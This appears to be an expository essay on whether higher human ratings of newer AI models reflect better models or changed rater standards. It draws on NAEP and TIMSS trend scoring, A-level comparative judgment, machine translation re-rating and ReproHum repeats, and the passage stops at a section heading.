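# Rating stored outputs of earlier AI models again to tell better models from changed standards

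## Why a higher score for a newer model may reflect its judges

Human evaluation is one of the main ways to measure how good an AI model is. Raters score a model's answers or judge whether they are better than another model's, and developers and the public compare models by combining many of these judgments. The method suits tasks with no answer key, such as drafting a letter or explaining a contract, but the results depend on the raters' standards, which can change. When a model from 2026 scores higher than an older model did in 2023, the newer model may be better, or raters may be rewarding different things.

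One way to check is to have present-day raters judge the older model's *stored outputs* again. A stored output is a response saved when an earlier model produced it and later shown to raters unchanged. It is not obvious that stored outputs can separate a gain in ability from a change in the judges, because judges can change in more than one way.

### When users say a model got worse

Falling scores pose the same puzzle as rising ones, and users have argued about them publicly since 2023. That July, many ChatGPT users suspected that GPT-4, the model behind the paid version, was getting dumber. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI executive, replied that each new version was smarter than the one before, and guessed that heavy users start to notice problems they had missed. Digital Trends' *Study shows a downturn in OpenAI's GPT-4 response quality* (2023) covered both his post and a study released six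 days later, in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 behaved differently on several tasks. When asked whether a certain prime number was prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered no and gave no reasoning.

So within a week the public had heard both explanations, that the judges had changed and that the system had. The kind of change the study had found was also open to debate. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4's ability to identify primes probably did not change much between March and June, although its answers did. Later in 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy" and gave incomplete answers, especially when writing code. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reports that OpenAI said it had not updated GPT-4 Turbo since November 11, but acknowledged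 that answers to some prompts might have gotten worse.

It would be easy to conclude that the users were imagining things. Two later episodes at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went the other way. In August 2025 users began to report worse answers from Claude, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* put the blame on three infrastructure bugs. In the spring of 2026 the complaints were about Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes, all of them in the product around the model:

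- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to cut long waits.
- On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn, and Claude seemed forgetful.
- On April 16 it added an instruction that capped the length of replies. One of its broader tests later showed a 3% drop from this.

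None of this affected the API, which outside developers use to call the models directly. Users of Claude Code were getting worse answers from a model that had not changed. Both times, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the first reports from normal variation in user feedback. In 2026, neither its staff's own use nor its internal tests reproduced the problems at first.

Complaints about an AI product are poor evidence of what caused them. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out that a declining product and a rising standard would lead to the same complaints, and that in ordinary use the model behind a product name, the people complaining and the questions they ask can all change together. They argue that to tell the two explanations apart, people have to judge the same unchanged product repeatedly over a long period without knowing which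 product it is, and someone has to record each judgment when it is made. They found a set of votes that comes close to meeting these conditions, in which people judged unchanged models more harshly as the months went by.

### The trouble with scoring each model when it comes out

Suppose a developer has raters score each new version only in the month it appears, a practice called *rating at release*. The 2023 model is then judged only in 2023, and the 2026 model only in 2026, so a rise in scores between them could come from the models, the raters, or both. Hiring ten times as many raters would reduce random error but would not solve this problem, because the extra raters would still judge the old model only in 2023.

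Changed standards can make scores at release understate or overstate progress. Chen and colleagues draw on adaptation-level theory, set out by the psychologist Harry Helson in 1964, which holds that people judge a thing against a reference formed from all their experience of similar things. If that reference rises as models improve, scores at release understate progress, and a much better model may score no higher than its predecessor. Chen and colleagues also cite a case of ratings drifting upwards. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden found that average feedback scores on one online labour market rose sharply with no matching rise in quality, so the same score came to carry less information.

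A change in judges can mean that the same people have come to judge differently or that different people are judging. Research on online reviews has mostly attributed changes in ratings to turnover, with early buyers tending to like a product more than later ones do, and later reviewers reacting to the reviews already posted. Either kind of change shifts the scores published at release without any change in the model, but the two need different remedies. Bringing back the original raters would correct for turnover but not for changes in those raters' own standards.

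### Two uses for a stored output

Raters can score stored answers again years later to detect drift in scoring. Because the answers haven't changed, any difference between the old and new averages that is too big for chance must come from the raters or their working conditions, such as the instructions or the other answers they saw that day. If answers that averaged 7 out of 10 in 2023 average 6 in 2026, the later raters are a point harsher on those answers. An unchanged item rated in different periods to detect such shifts is called an *anchor*.

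The other use is to keep drift out of the comparison between models, which doesn't require the old scores. One pool of raters, in one period, judges old and new outputs mixed together, preferably without knowing which is which. In such a *joint rating*, the raters are equally strict with both models, so their strictness cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. A joint rating alone cannot show how far raters' standards have moved since 2023, because it contains no ratings from 2023. Researchers who kept the original scores and also mix the stored outputs with new ones can both measure the drift and compare the models without it.

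Keeping an old model running is a near substitute for storing its outputs. The scores of a *frozen model*, one whose version does not change, can also serve as an anchor over time. But the model still writes new answers to new prompts, so its score might fall because people have begun to ask harder questions or because the company now serves it with different settings. Chen and colleagues used frozen models and say that fixed pairs of prompt and answer would be a stricter anchor. Stored outputs can go stale, though. An answer about tax rules that was correct in 2023 may be wrong by 2026, so a rater may mark it down without having become harsher.

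### Harsher raters, or raters with a different taste

So far the concern has mostly been *severity*, which is how demanding raters are of all outputs alike. Raters can also change in their *taste for style*, which is how much they reward surface features such as length, bold text, lists or a friendly tone. These two kinds of change affect a joint rating very differently.

An older model might write short, plain paragraphs, while a newer one writes long answers with headings and lists. If raters become more severe and take a point off every answer, the gap between the models stays the same. If raters instead come to like headings and lists, only the newer model's scores rise, and the gap widens although neither model's ability has changed. Mixing the two models' outputs together doesn't prevent this, because all the raters have present-day tastes. Of these two changes, then, only the change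 in taste can favour newer models in a joint rating. It is also hard to detect from anchors alone, because if all the stored outputs share the old style, a growing preference for the new style may lower their scores just as rising severity would.

Raters can have good reason to reward style. A numbered list of steps may be easier to follow than a paragraph, and a rater who prefers it is then responding to something useful. The concern is that raters' preference for a style may have grown since the old outputs were produced, which would make the same pair of answers look further apart now than it did then.

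Peer review provides evidence that this kind of taste changes. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) covers about 124,000 reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. It reverses the stored-output design by holding a rater fixed instead of the outputs, comparing human reviewers with a "frozen rater", a language model with a fixed prompt that applies the same scoring throughout. Human reviewers came to put less weight on lexical complexity, roughly how elaborate the vocabulary is. The shift was limited to cues that had become easy to produce, and the frozen rater kept rewarding those cues. This is a change in taste for style in the sense used here, because it depends on how a paper reads and would not affect all papers equally.

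Reviewers came to value a feature less once anybody could produce it, whereas the fear about AI ratings is that raters move towards what models produce. The evidence doesn't show whether reviewers deliberately discounted polish that had become easy to produce or simply came to like it less. The frozen rater is also only one model family under one prompt, and human reviewers agree with each other only weakly (a correlation of about 0.34). Nor is the frozen rater a neutral standard, since an automated judge that learns from human scores keeps applying whatever preferences people had at the time.

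### Scores and choices

How much a change in the judges matters depends partly on the question they answer. To give an *absolute verdict*, such as "seven out of ten" or "not acceptable", a judge compares an output with a standard they have in mind. To give a *relative verdict*, a judge sees two outputs side by side and chooses the better one.

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people vote mainly by choosing the better of two answers from anonymous models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that the site uses this method because it is difficult to set a consistent grading rubric for a large crowd. Voters can also choose a tie or "both are bad". The last option is an absolute verdict, even though it comes from a comparison, because the voter is saying that neither answer was good enough.

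In Chen and colleagues' simple model of that vote, the voter perceives some quality in each answer and picks the better one, or rejects both if even the better one falls below the voter's threshold. More rejections of the same two models could therefore mean that the threshold has gone up or that voters look more closely and notice flaws they used to miss, and we can't tell which from the votes alone. Closer scrutiny counts as severity only to the extent that it lowers the perceived quality of every answer equally, and it may well lower that of a careless answer more.

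Choosing between two visible answers requires no threshold, so the choice should hold steady when the threshold drifts. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a higher threshold turns some former choices into rejections, and that the stronger model's share of the remaining choices stays the same only if the comparisons that drop out resemble those that stay in. Relative verdicts also don't protect against a change in taste, since a voter who has come to like lists will choose the answer with the list.

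To get from many choices to a ranking, leaderboards commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a strength number, and the gap between two numbers gives the predicted chance that one model beats the other. On the 400-point scale familiar from chess, with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the formula is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

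With a gap of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is about 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the time. Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point gap gives odds of ten to one. Chiang and colleagues write the same model with natural logarithms, which changes only the size of the units.

Ratings of this kind only show how models compare with each other. Adding 50 points to every model's rating would change no prediction, so the scale needs a fixed point. Chen and colleagues set one GPT-4 version at 1000. In their ratings, a tie and a "both are bad" vote each count as half a win for both models, so two excellent answers have the same effect on the ratings as two hopeless ones.

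### Raters who learn from the models they rate

Developers use human ratings to train models as well as to measure them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare or grade a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they approved. If a developer pools ratings from several years, the training data may mix different standards, and an answer that passed in one year might fail in another. Leaderboards give developers another incentive to seek high ratings. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had gathered around 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and leading developers were citing its rankings.

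This can create a loop. Raters approve of a certain kind of answer, developers train models to give it, and people who use those models every day read a great deal of it. Some of those people become the next raters, and they may have come to expect that kind of answer. If they rated stored answers from 2023 alongside new ones in 2026, they would then judge the old answers by expectations that the newer models helped form.

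Nobody has yet measured well how strong the loop is. Chen and colleagues had no record of what other AI systems their voters had used, and the ICLR reviewers came to favour an easily produced cue less rather than more. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most direct test would be to have some people work with stronger AI and others with weaker AI on matched tasks, then have both groups rate the same saved pairs of answers.

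## School testing: rescoring earlier pupils' answers as routine

Testing agencies that track pupils over many years have a similar problem to AI developers. If nine-year-olds score higher on a written reading question in 2020 than in 2012, they may read better, or the markers may have become more lenient. Three large programmes check for this by having current markers re-mark some old answers: the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the United States; TIMSS, which compares mathematics and science across countries every four years; and its sister study PIRLS, which covers reading.

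NAEP calls the practice *trend scoring*. According to its documentation, the 2000 science assessment already required trend scoring to show statistically that scores from different years were comparable. It applies to *constructed responses*, the answers that pupils write themselves, since a computer can mark multiple choice. NAEP reports that 128 scorers scored about two million constructed responses in mathematics in 2022.

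### How the old answers reach the new scorers

Each question has a *scoring guide*, which describes what earns each score and gives real pupils' answers as examples. NAEP's scorers need a university degree and train on one question at a time. For the more complex questions, they must first pass a test on answers that already have scores. They score answers one at a time on a screen, without seeing anything else the pupil wrote. When a question is reused from an earlier assessment, they also rescore a pool of answers from that year, and staff compare the new scores with the original ones. Staff also record the scoring decisions for each question and review them before the next round.

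*Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) explains that each country receives 200 of its own pupils' answers from the previous cycle to rescore for each question in the check. Everyone who scores the blocks containing these questions has to take part, and they rescore the old answers during the main scoring. If they did so in a separate session weeks later, a difference in scores could come from the session. TIMSS also keeps the same scoring guide for any question it reuses.

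A testing programme can choose which old answers to rescore by sampling them in proportion to how often each score was originally given, taking equal numbers from each score level, or mixing the two methods. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) warn that standard statistics can be biased if analysts ignore the sampling method.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 answers to a right-or-wrong question include 900 good ones and 100 bad ones, and that scorers misjudge one in ten of each kind. The first team passes 820 answers (810 good, 10 bad) and fails 180, half of which are actually good. A second team, exactly as strict and as accurate as the first, then rescores 100 of the passed answers and 100 of the failed ones. It passes about 89 of the old passes and 50 of the old failures. The pass rate in this sample rises from 50% to about 70%, which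 would look like much greater leniency, although the standard is the same. A random sample of all the answers would have given about 82% both times.

### What agreement figures leave out

The simplest statistic is *exact agreement*, the share of old answers that get the same score both times. It rarely reaches 100%, because even two scorers working in the same week sometimes disagree. NAEP therefore compares agreement across years with the agreement between two scorers in the earlier year. The first figure should be within 8 percent of the second for questions with two or three possible scores, and within 10 percent for questions with four to six. The expected level of agreement also depends on the task. It should approach 100% on a simple mathematics question, while 60% is acceptable for a complex piece of writing scored on a six-point scale.

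High agreement can come cheaply if nearly every answer gets the same score. NAEP also uses Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement to be expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement. If two teams each passed 90% of answers at random, they would agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). With that much chance agreement, an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only about 0.44. NAEP requires a kappa above 0.7 for questions with two or three possible scores and above 0.6 for those with four to six. Staff investigate questions that miss the threshold.

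In 2020, scorers re-marked answers that nine-year-olds had written in 2012 to three reading questions, 1,000 per question. NAEP's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* reports exact agreement of 77%, 93% and 83% between the original and new scores, with kappas of 0.66, 0.86 and 0.69. All three kappas are above the 0.6 threshold that applies to these questions.

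TIMSS gets similar results. Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues (2025) report in *Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data* that, on international average, scorers in 2023 gave 88% to 96% of answers the same score as the 2019 scorers had, depending on subject and grade. Two scorers in the same country and year agreed on 94% to 97%. Scorers four years apart therefore seem to disagree only a little more often, though the two sets of figures don't cover the same questions. In the 2021 round of PIRLS (2023), average agreement with earlier scores was 90% in Azerbaijan and 97% in Finland. Agreement was lower on some questions, falling to 68% in Azerbaijan and to 76% in England, where the average was 94%.

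These percentages don't measure whether scorers became harsher. On the NAEP question with 83% agreement, 170 of the 1,000 answers got a different score in 2020. If all 170 had dropped by one point, the average would have fallen by 0.17 points, which is a change in severity. The average would have stayed the same if half had gone up a point and half down, because the scorers would have been inconsistent but no harsher overall. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) mentions a second common check, a t-statistic on the two averages, which compares the shift with what chance would produce. This check is more useful than percent agreement for telling whether standards have moved.

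### When the standard has moved

If staff notice a shift during scoring, they can retrain the scorers and have them mark the question again. If they notice it later, they can stop using the question to link the two years. NAEP may scale a question separately for each year if pupils' responses to it differ markedly between assessments, which comes close to treating it as a new question. TIMSS considers dropping a reused question that performed very differently in the new cycle, but its staff want more than one kind of evidence first. They dropped few questions in 2023, most of them because of translation problems.

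Sometimes results cannot be compared across years. NAEP has no cross-year agreement figures for its 2008 arts assessment, because the scoring procedures had changed, or for its 2011 writing assessment, because pupils took it on computers for the first time.

It is also possible to keep the question and correct the scores. Tan, Ricker and Puhan (2010), in *Single- Versus Double-Scoring of Trend Responses in Trend Score Equating*, examine a method of this kind. Equating means converting scores from one test, or one round of scoring, to the scale of another. The rescored answers make this possible because each of them has a score from both teams. Suppose essays get 0 to 6 points and the averages come out like this:

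| | Scored in 2012 | Scored in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Essays written in 2012 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Essays written in 2020 | none | 3.3 |

Pupils' original scores fell from 3.4 to 3.3, but the 2020 scorers rated the old essays 0.3 points lower than the original scorers did. Adding those 0.3 points to the new pupils' score gives 3.6, a gain of 0.2. This *drift correction* subtracts the change in scores on the anchors from the change in scores on the items of interest.

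$$(3.3 - 3.4) - (3.1 - 3.4) = 3.3 - 3.1 = 0.2$$

The original average of 3.4 cancels out, leaving the gap that a joint rating measures directly, if the rescored essays are representative of all the old ones.

Adding a constant assumes that scorers became harsher by the same amount on every essay. *Linear equating* relaxes this by matching the spread of the scores as well as their average. If the standard deviation on the old essays was 1.2 in 2012 and 1.0 in 2020, a 2020 score of $x$ converts to

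$$3.4 + \frac{1.2}{1.0}\,(x - 3.1)$$

A 4.1 becomes 4.6 and a 2.1 becomes 2.2, so strong essays get back half a point and weak ones only a tenth.

Both versions assume that the scorers' standards shifted by the same amount for the old essays and the new ones. Rescoring hundreds of essays measures the average shift much more precisely than repeating a single item would. But if scorers have come to like something that only the 2020 pupils do, the old essays may show no shift, however many are rescored, and the correction would be zero.

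### Exam scripts from the 1960s in front of present-day judges

Trend scoring needs the same question and scoring guide each time, but exams taken decades apart usually share neither. Comparing such exams has long been a political issue in Britain, because many people believe that A-levels, the exams pupils take at about 18, have become easier.

Ian Jones, Chris Wheadon and colleagues tested the belief for mathematics in *Fifty years of A-level mathematics*, which Loughborough University (2016) called the most robust study of its kind. They used *comparative judgment*, in which experts pick the better of two scripts and their choices are combined into one scale, much as votes are on Chatbot Arena. According to *Are exams getting easier?*, published by Wheadon's organisation, No More Marking, the team used 66 archived responses from 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012. The team chose pure mathematics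 because its content had not changed too much. They typeset all the questions afresh and had the candidates' answers rewritten, so that old paper and handwriting would not influence the experts.

Schools Week's *A level maths standards not as good as the 1960s* reports that a present-day B was worth only an E from the 1960s, with no evidence of a decline since the 1990s. The original grades were ratings at release, awarded by the examiners of each period, so a table of grades by year would have treated a 1964 B and a 2012 B as equal. The joint rating showed that they were not equal, but it does not show why, because a grade reflects both how hard the paper was and how generously examiners marked it.

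Like all judges in a joint rating, these had present-day tastes. Rewriting the scripts removed the most obvious signs of their age, and some evidence suggests that such signs matter. Jones, Foster and Hunter (2022), in *Comparing examination standards without graded candidate scripts*, tried to replicate earlier results using exam papers alone, and found that they had to typeset the papers in a consistent format. But experts may also prefer the kind of mathematics that schools teach now, and typesetting would not remove that preference.

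A preference for modern work would have helped the 2012 scripts, but they still did worse than 1960s scripts with the same grade, so this preference can't explain the earlier decline. It could have hidden a small decline since the 1990s, so the second finding is weaker.

### What carries over to AI outputs

Much of the school procedure would work for AI outputs with little change. A developer can mix a random sample of stored outputs into each year's rating work, and should compare the averages of the old and new ratings as well as their agreement. The warning about selection also applies. If raters rescore only an old model's most notorious failures, the average will probably go up even if the raters are exactly as strict as before.

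The scoring guide is much harder to carry over to rating AI outputs, and the high agreement figures depend heavily on it. Scorers in 2019 and 2023 agreed on about nine answers in ten while applying the same written criteria. Bookbinder and colleagues add that TIMSS trains scorers to judge whether the mathematics or science is correct and not to take marks off for grammar, punctuation or spelling. This limits the influence of scorers' taste in style as well as their severity. The TIMSS figures are therefore weak evidence of how stable people's judgments would be if they were simply asked which answer they liked.

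In an open preference vote, such as Chatbot Arena's, people pick the better answer without a scoring guide. In school testing, if a scorer gives credit for an answer that is wrong under the guide, a supervisor can point to the guide and retrain the scorer. But if voters in 2026 like a friendly tone more than voters did in 2023, there is no written standard for deciding whether either group is mistaken. Developers could write guides for tasks with fairly clear criteria, such as whether a summary leaves out a key fact, but it is harder to see what a lasting guide to "the better answer" would contain.

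A bias towards recent work is also a bigger problem for AI ratings than it was for the A-level study. In that study, it would have counted against the finding that 1960s candidates were stronger. When raters compare a new model's answers with an old model's, a bias towards the newer style would raise the new model's ratings, just as a real gain in ability would.

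## Outputs of older language systems rated again

In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, invited readers to compare recent machine translations with some from ten years earlier, and judged the earlier ones more readable. But the earlier systems had translated simple, selected text, so the difference may have come from the text. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues retell the episode in *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation* (2012) and complain that their field still had no good way to track progress over time.

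In WMT, a yearly machine translation competition, teams' systems translate the same test text. From 2007, judges mainly ranked five rival translations from best to worst. These rankings can identify each year's winner, but they can't show whether the 2012 winner was better than the 2007 winner, because no judge saw the two together. The judges were also inconsistent. From 2010 to 2012, kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, fell from 0.44 to 0.28 between different judges, and from 0.60 to 0.46 when the same judge saw the same pair of translations twice.

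### One crowd for two competitions

Most of the same team then published *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014), for which one crowd rated both the best systems' translations from WMT 2007 and those from WMT 2012. The study covered seven language pairs: German, French and Spanish into and out of English, and Czech into English.

The raters were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They saw one translation at a time and couldn't change earlier ratings. For *fluency*, they marked on an unnumbered 100-point scale how far they agreed that the text was fluent. For *adequacy*, a separate task, they marked how well the text expressed the meaning of a human reference translation. They never saw the source text, so they only needed to know the language of the translation. A rating took 13 seconds for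 fluency and 18 for adequacy.

These are absolute verdicts, which depend on each worker's own standard and attention. To catch careless workers, the team gave out translations in packages of 100:

- 70 ordinary system outputs
- 10 deliberately damaged copies of some of those outputs
- 10 exact repeats
- 10 human reference translations

At least 40 other ratings came between an output and its repeat or damaged copy. For the fluency task, the team damaged a translation by moving two words to random places. Moving words would hardly change how much meaning survives, so for adequacy they cut consecutive words, such as four from a sentence of 9 to 15 words.

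The team kept a worker's ratings only if the worker scored the damaged copies significantly lower than the originals. This reduced the fluency raters from 557 to 321 and the adequacy raters from 542 to 283. The test checked only whether workers rated carefully, so a worker could disagree with every expert and still pass. For about 99% of those who passed, the average scores for exact repeats differed from the first scores by no more than chance would explain. This shows that their standards held steady over one package of ratings, but not that they would hold steady over years.

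Altogether the workers rated more than 220,000 translations, and about 140,000 of those ratings came from workers who passed. Assessing a system cost about US$30, and the workers who failed roughly doubled the annotation cost.

### Correcting for a harder test

The two winners had translated different texts, and the 2012 text might have been harder. To correct for this, Graham and colleagues had a single current system translate both test sets, and the same crowd rated those translations too. For Spanish to English, the adequacy scores were:

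| | 2007 test text | 2012 test text |
|---|---|---|
| Best system of that year | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Current system | 68.0 | 56.9 |

On the raw scores, the 2012 winner was 3.3 points worse than the 2007 winner. But the current system also scored 11.1 points lower on the 2012 text, and since it was the same system both times, the team put this down to the text. Writing BEST for the year's best system and CURR for the current one, the corrected gain is

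$$\text{gain} = (\text{BEST}_{12} - \text{BEST}_{07}) + (\text{CURR}_{07} - \text{CURR}_{12})$$

For Spanish to English this gives −3.3 + 11.1 = 7.8 points. The arithmetic resembles the drift correction in school testing, but it uses the unchanged current system to measure a change in the test, rather than unchanged old essays to measure a change in the scorers.

Across the seven language pairs, fluency rose by an average of 10.4 points and adequacy by 10.3. Czech to English started low and gained more than 20 points on both. English to German gained nothing in fluency and 2.9 points in adequacy.

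Much of this comes from the correction. The raw difference in adequacy between the two years' winners was only 2.0 points, and the other 8.3 came from the current system's scores. The formula can be rearranged to show what the gain depends on:

$$\text{gain} = (\text{CURR}_{07} - \text{BEST}_{07}) - (\text{CURR}_{12} - \text{BEST}_{12})$$

Each bracket now shows how far a year's winner trailed the current system on the same text. For adequacy, the 2007 winners trailed by 11.0 points on average and the 2012 winners by 0.7. Nearly all of the measured gain therefore comes from the current system's lead on the 2007 text, so anything that gave the current system an unfair advantage on that text would inflate the gain.

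The current system may have had the advantage of having seen the text before. The 2007 test set was several years old by then, and training on that text and its reference translations would have made the system do unusually well. The paper reports no check for this. The scores on BLEU, a formula that measures how closely a translation matches a reference, do not rule this out. From Czech to English, the current system scored 52.3 on the 2007 text and only 25.0 on the 2012 text, while the winning systems from those years scored 25.1 and 22.4. Graham and colleagues suggest that harder text may hurt some language pairs more than others, but earlier exposure to the 2007 text could have produced a similar drop.

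The correction also assumes that harder text lowers every system's score by the same number of points. If it lowers weak systems' scores more, the 2007 winners would have lost more points than the current system did on the 2012 text, and the true gain would be larger than the estimate. Running the 2007 systems on the 2012 text would have settled this, but that requires working copies of the systems, not just their saved outputs.

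### Strictness cancels, taste does not

Harsh raters are not a problem for this design, since strictness cancels in a joint rating. The team also converted each rating $x$ into a standardised score,

$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

where $m$ is the average of all that worker's ratings and $s$ is their standard deviation. This puts a worker who rates everything between 60 and 80 on the same footing as one who uses the whole scale. The average gains were 0.34 for fluency and 0.32 for adequacy, or about a third of the usual spread in a worker's ratings.

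The ten points still measure progress by the standards of crowd raters in the early 2010s. Raters in 2007 might have minded clumsy wording less, or a missing phrase more. The study wasn't designed to test whether standards had changed, and subtracting WMT's 2007 fluency and adequacy scores from the later ones wouldn't show it either, because the 2007 judges used five-point scales.

I expect taste to matter less here than in a comparison of chatbots, because raters judge adequacy against the meaning of a reference translation. Fluency is not judged that way, so a change in taste that favoured the newer systems' phrasing should have raised fluency more than adequacy. The two gains were almost equal, but this is only weak evidence against such a change, because raters find fluency and adequacy hard to separate. In WMT's 2007 evaluation, the two scores were highly correlated.

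Automatic measures give some further support, since a fixed formula scores text the same way every year. The corrected gain was 13.5 points on BLEU and 7.1 on METEOR, another such formula. However, both corrections depend on the same current system, and without correction METEOR shows a drop of one point. These results make a change in human taste a less likely explanation for the gain, but they don't address the possibility that the current system had been trained on the 2007 text.

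### New raters for evaluations already published

Unlike this study, another set of studies has two comparable rounds of scores for the same old outputs. ReproHum, a project involving many university labs, repeats published human evaluations of language systems as closely as possible. Labs reported their results at ReproNLP, a yearly event that probably ended with its 2025 edition. The project aimed to test whether evaluations can be reproduced, not whether standards drift, but in each repeat later raters score stored outputs.

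The repeats reported by Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, and by Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, include five papers whose raters scored outputs on a numerical scale. Castro Ferreira and colleagues published theirs in 2018, Feng and colleagues in 2021, and the groups led by Yao, August and Reif in 2022. Averaging the scores of all the systems in each evaluation, including human-written texts where raters scored them too, gives:

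| Original evaluation | Scale | Original raters | Original average | Average in repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro Ferreira (2018), clarity of text generated from data | 1–7 | 60 | 5.10 | 4.97 |
| Feng (2021), informativeness of meeting summaries | 1–5 | 4 | 3.41 | 2.39 and 2.33 |
| Yao (2022), readability of questions and answers on children's stories | 1–5 | 5 | 4.58 | 4.47 and 3.79 |
| August (2022), fluency of scientific definitions | 1–4 | 2 | 3.08 | 2.66 and 2.41 |
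| Reif (2022), meaning kept when a sentence changes style | 0–100 | 6 | 84.0 | 62.8 |

In all five papers, later raters gave the old outputs a lower average than the earlier raters had. If later raters were as likely to be lenient as harsh, this would happen at most once in 32 times. Rising standards would produce this pattern, and it deserves more attention than it has had. The organisers' main statistic measures how far apart the scores are and ignores the direction.

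But it is too early to call the fall in scores drift. Scores don't consistently fall more over longer gaps. Over the longest gap, from 2018 to 2024, they fell by only 0.13 on a seven-point scale. The readability scores fell by 0.11 between the original paper and the 2024 repeat, and were then 0.68 lower in the 2025 repeat. Expectations of AI may have risen in that year, but a different group of raters is a simpler explanation. The 2024 team was also outside ReproHum and didn't have to follow its common procedure exactly.

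Most of these averages rest on very few people. Suppose that raters' personal averages on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.5, because some people are stricter than others. The difference between two separate pools of $n$ raters then has a standard deviation of

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With four raters in each pool, the standard error of the gap between the pools' average ratings is about 0.35, so a gap of 0.7 or more would occur about one time in twenty even if standards hadn't changed. With 60 raters in each pool, the standard error is about 0.09. Having the same four people rate more outputs wouldn't help, because their personal strictness would still affect the average. In the table, the evaluation with 60 raters also changed least relative to its scale, and Belz and colleagues find that evaluations with more raters generally reproduce better.

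Chance differences between pools, however, should go in both directions, and these scores all fell. Drift is one possible reason, and another is that the original raters were closer to the work. In one evaluation that counted needless repetitions instead of scoring outputs, the paper's two authors did the original count and found 79 in one system's outputs. The two raters in the repeat found 156. Researchers may overlook faults in their own systems that outsiders notice. The overviews don't show how many of the original raters in the table were this close to the work, so this explanation remains a guess for those five papers.

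Evaluations in which raters choose between outputs reproduced much better, but they can't show how severe the raters are. In Hosking and Lapata's 2021 evaluation, raters chose which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original sentence. On a scale from −100 to +100, the best system scored 58 at first and 57 in both repeats, and the worst scored −39, then −46 and −45. Every choice gives a point to one system and takes one from another, so the scores add up to about zero regardless of how good the raters think the paraphrases are.

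### Two repeats that contradicted each other

Feng and colleagues' meeting summaries show how easily one could mistake an unreliable result for drift. Four raters had scored summaries by six systems, along with human-written ones, for how much of the key information they contained. Two labs repeated this for the 2024 event, each with four raters:

| Summaries by | Original | First repeat | Second repeat |
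|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.70 | 2.40 | 4.60 |
| HMNet, the best system at first | 3.52 | 2.20 | 2.68 |
| All six systems, average | 3.20 | 2.39 | 1.96 |

The two repeats gave very different results. In the first, the human summaries lost about half their score and ended up on a par with the machine summaries, and the correlation with the original scores was 0.01. In the second, the human summaries kept their score while the machine summaries lost more than a point, and the order of the systems held, with a correlation of 0.99. Taken alone, the second repeat might suggest that people in 2024 expected far more from a machine than people in 2021 had, but the first repeat does not show the same pattern.

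Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, examined three evaluations where two repeats contradicted each other, including this one. They gave groups of language models the raters' task to see which repeat their scores would match. For the meeting summaries, all nine groups agreed closely with the original and the second repeat, and not at all with the first. Huidrom and Belz suspect that the first repeat went wrong, perhaps because a coding error matched scores to the wrong summaries. In another of the three evaluations, the system that came last in the original came first in the second repeat. Huidrom and Belz suggest that a bug may have flipped the signs of the scores, but that would not explain why the other systems largely kept their order.

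The language models' agreement supports the order of the systems in the second repeat, but it can't show whether people had become stricter since 2021, because a correlation compares only the pattern of scores and not their level. Scores of 4, 3 and 2 correlate perfectly with scores of 3, 2 and 1. The models mostly gave higher scores than either set of human raters. For example, the weakest system in the second repeat averaged 2.92 in the original and 1.53 in the repeat, while the nine groups of models gave it between 3.03 and 4.13.

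If the first repeat did go wrong, the case for stricter standards rests on four raters in one lab, who may have been unusually hard on the machine summaries or used the bottom of the scale more freely. Showing that standards drifted requires knowing how much separate groups of raters differ in the same period. NAEP makes this comparison by checking agreement across years against agreement between scorers in one year. The ratings of August and colleagues' definitions come closest to meeting this requirement. The two labs that repeated the evaluation in 2024 differed from each other by 0.25 points and from the original average by more, 0.42 and 0.67 points. But each of those averages comes from two people, and there was only one group of raters in the original period. A developer saving outputs for later comparison could avoid the second problem by having at least two separate groups rate them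 now.

### The 2018 claim of human parity

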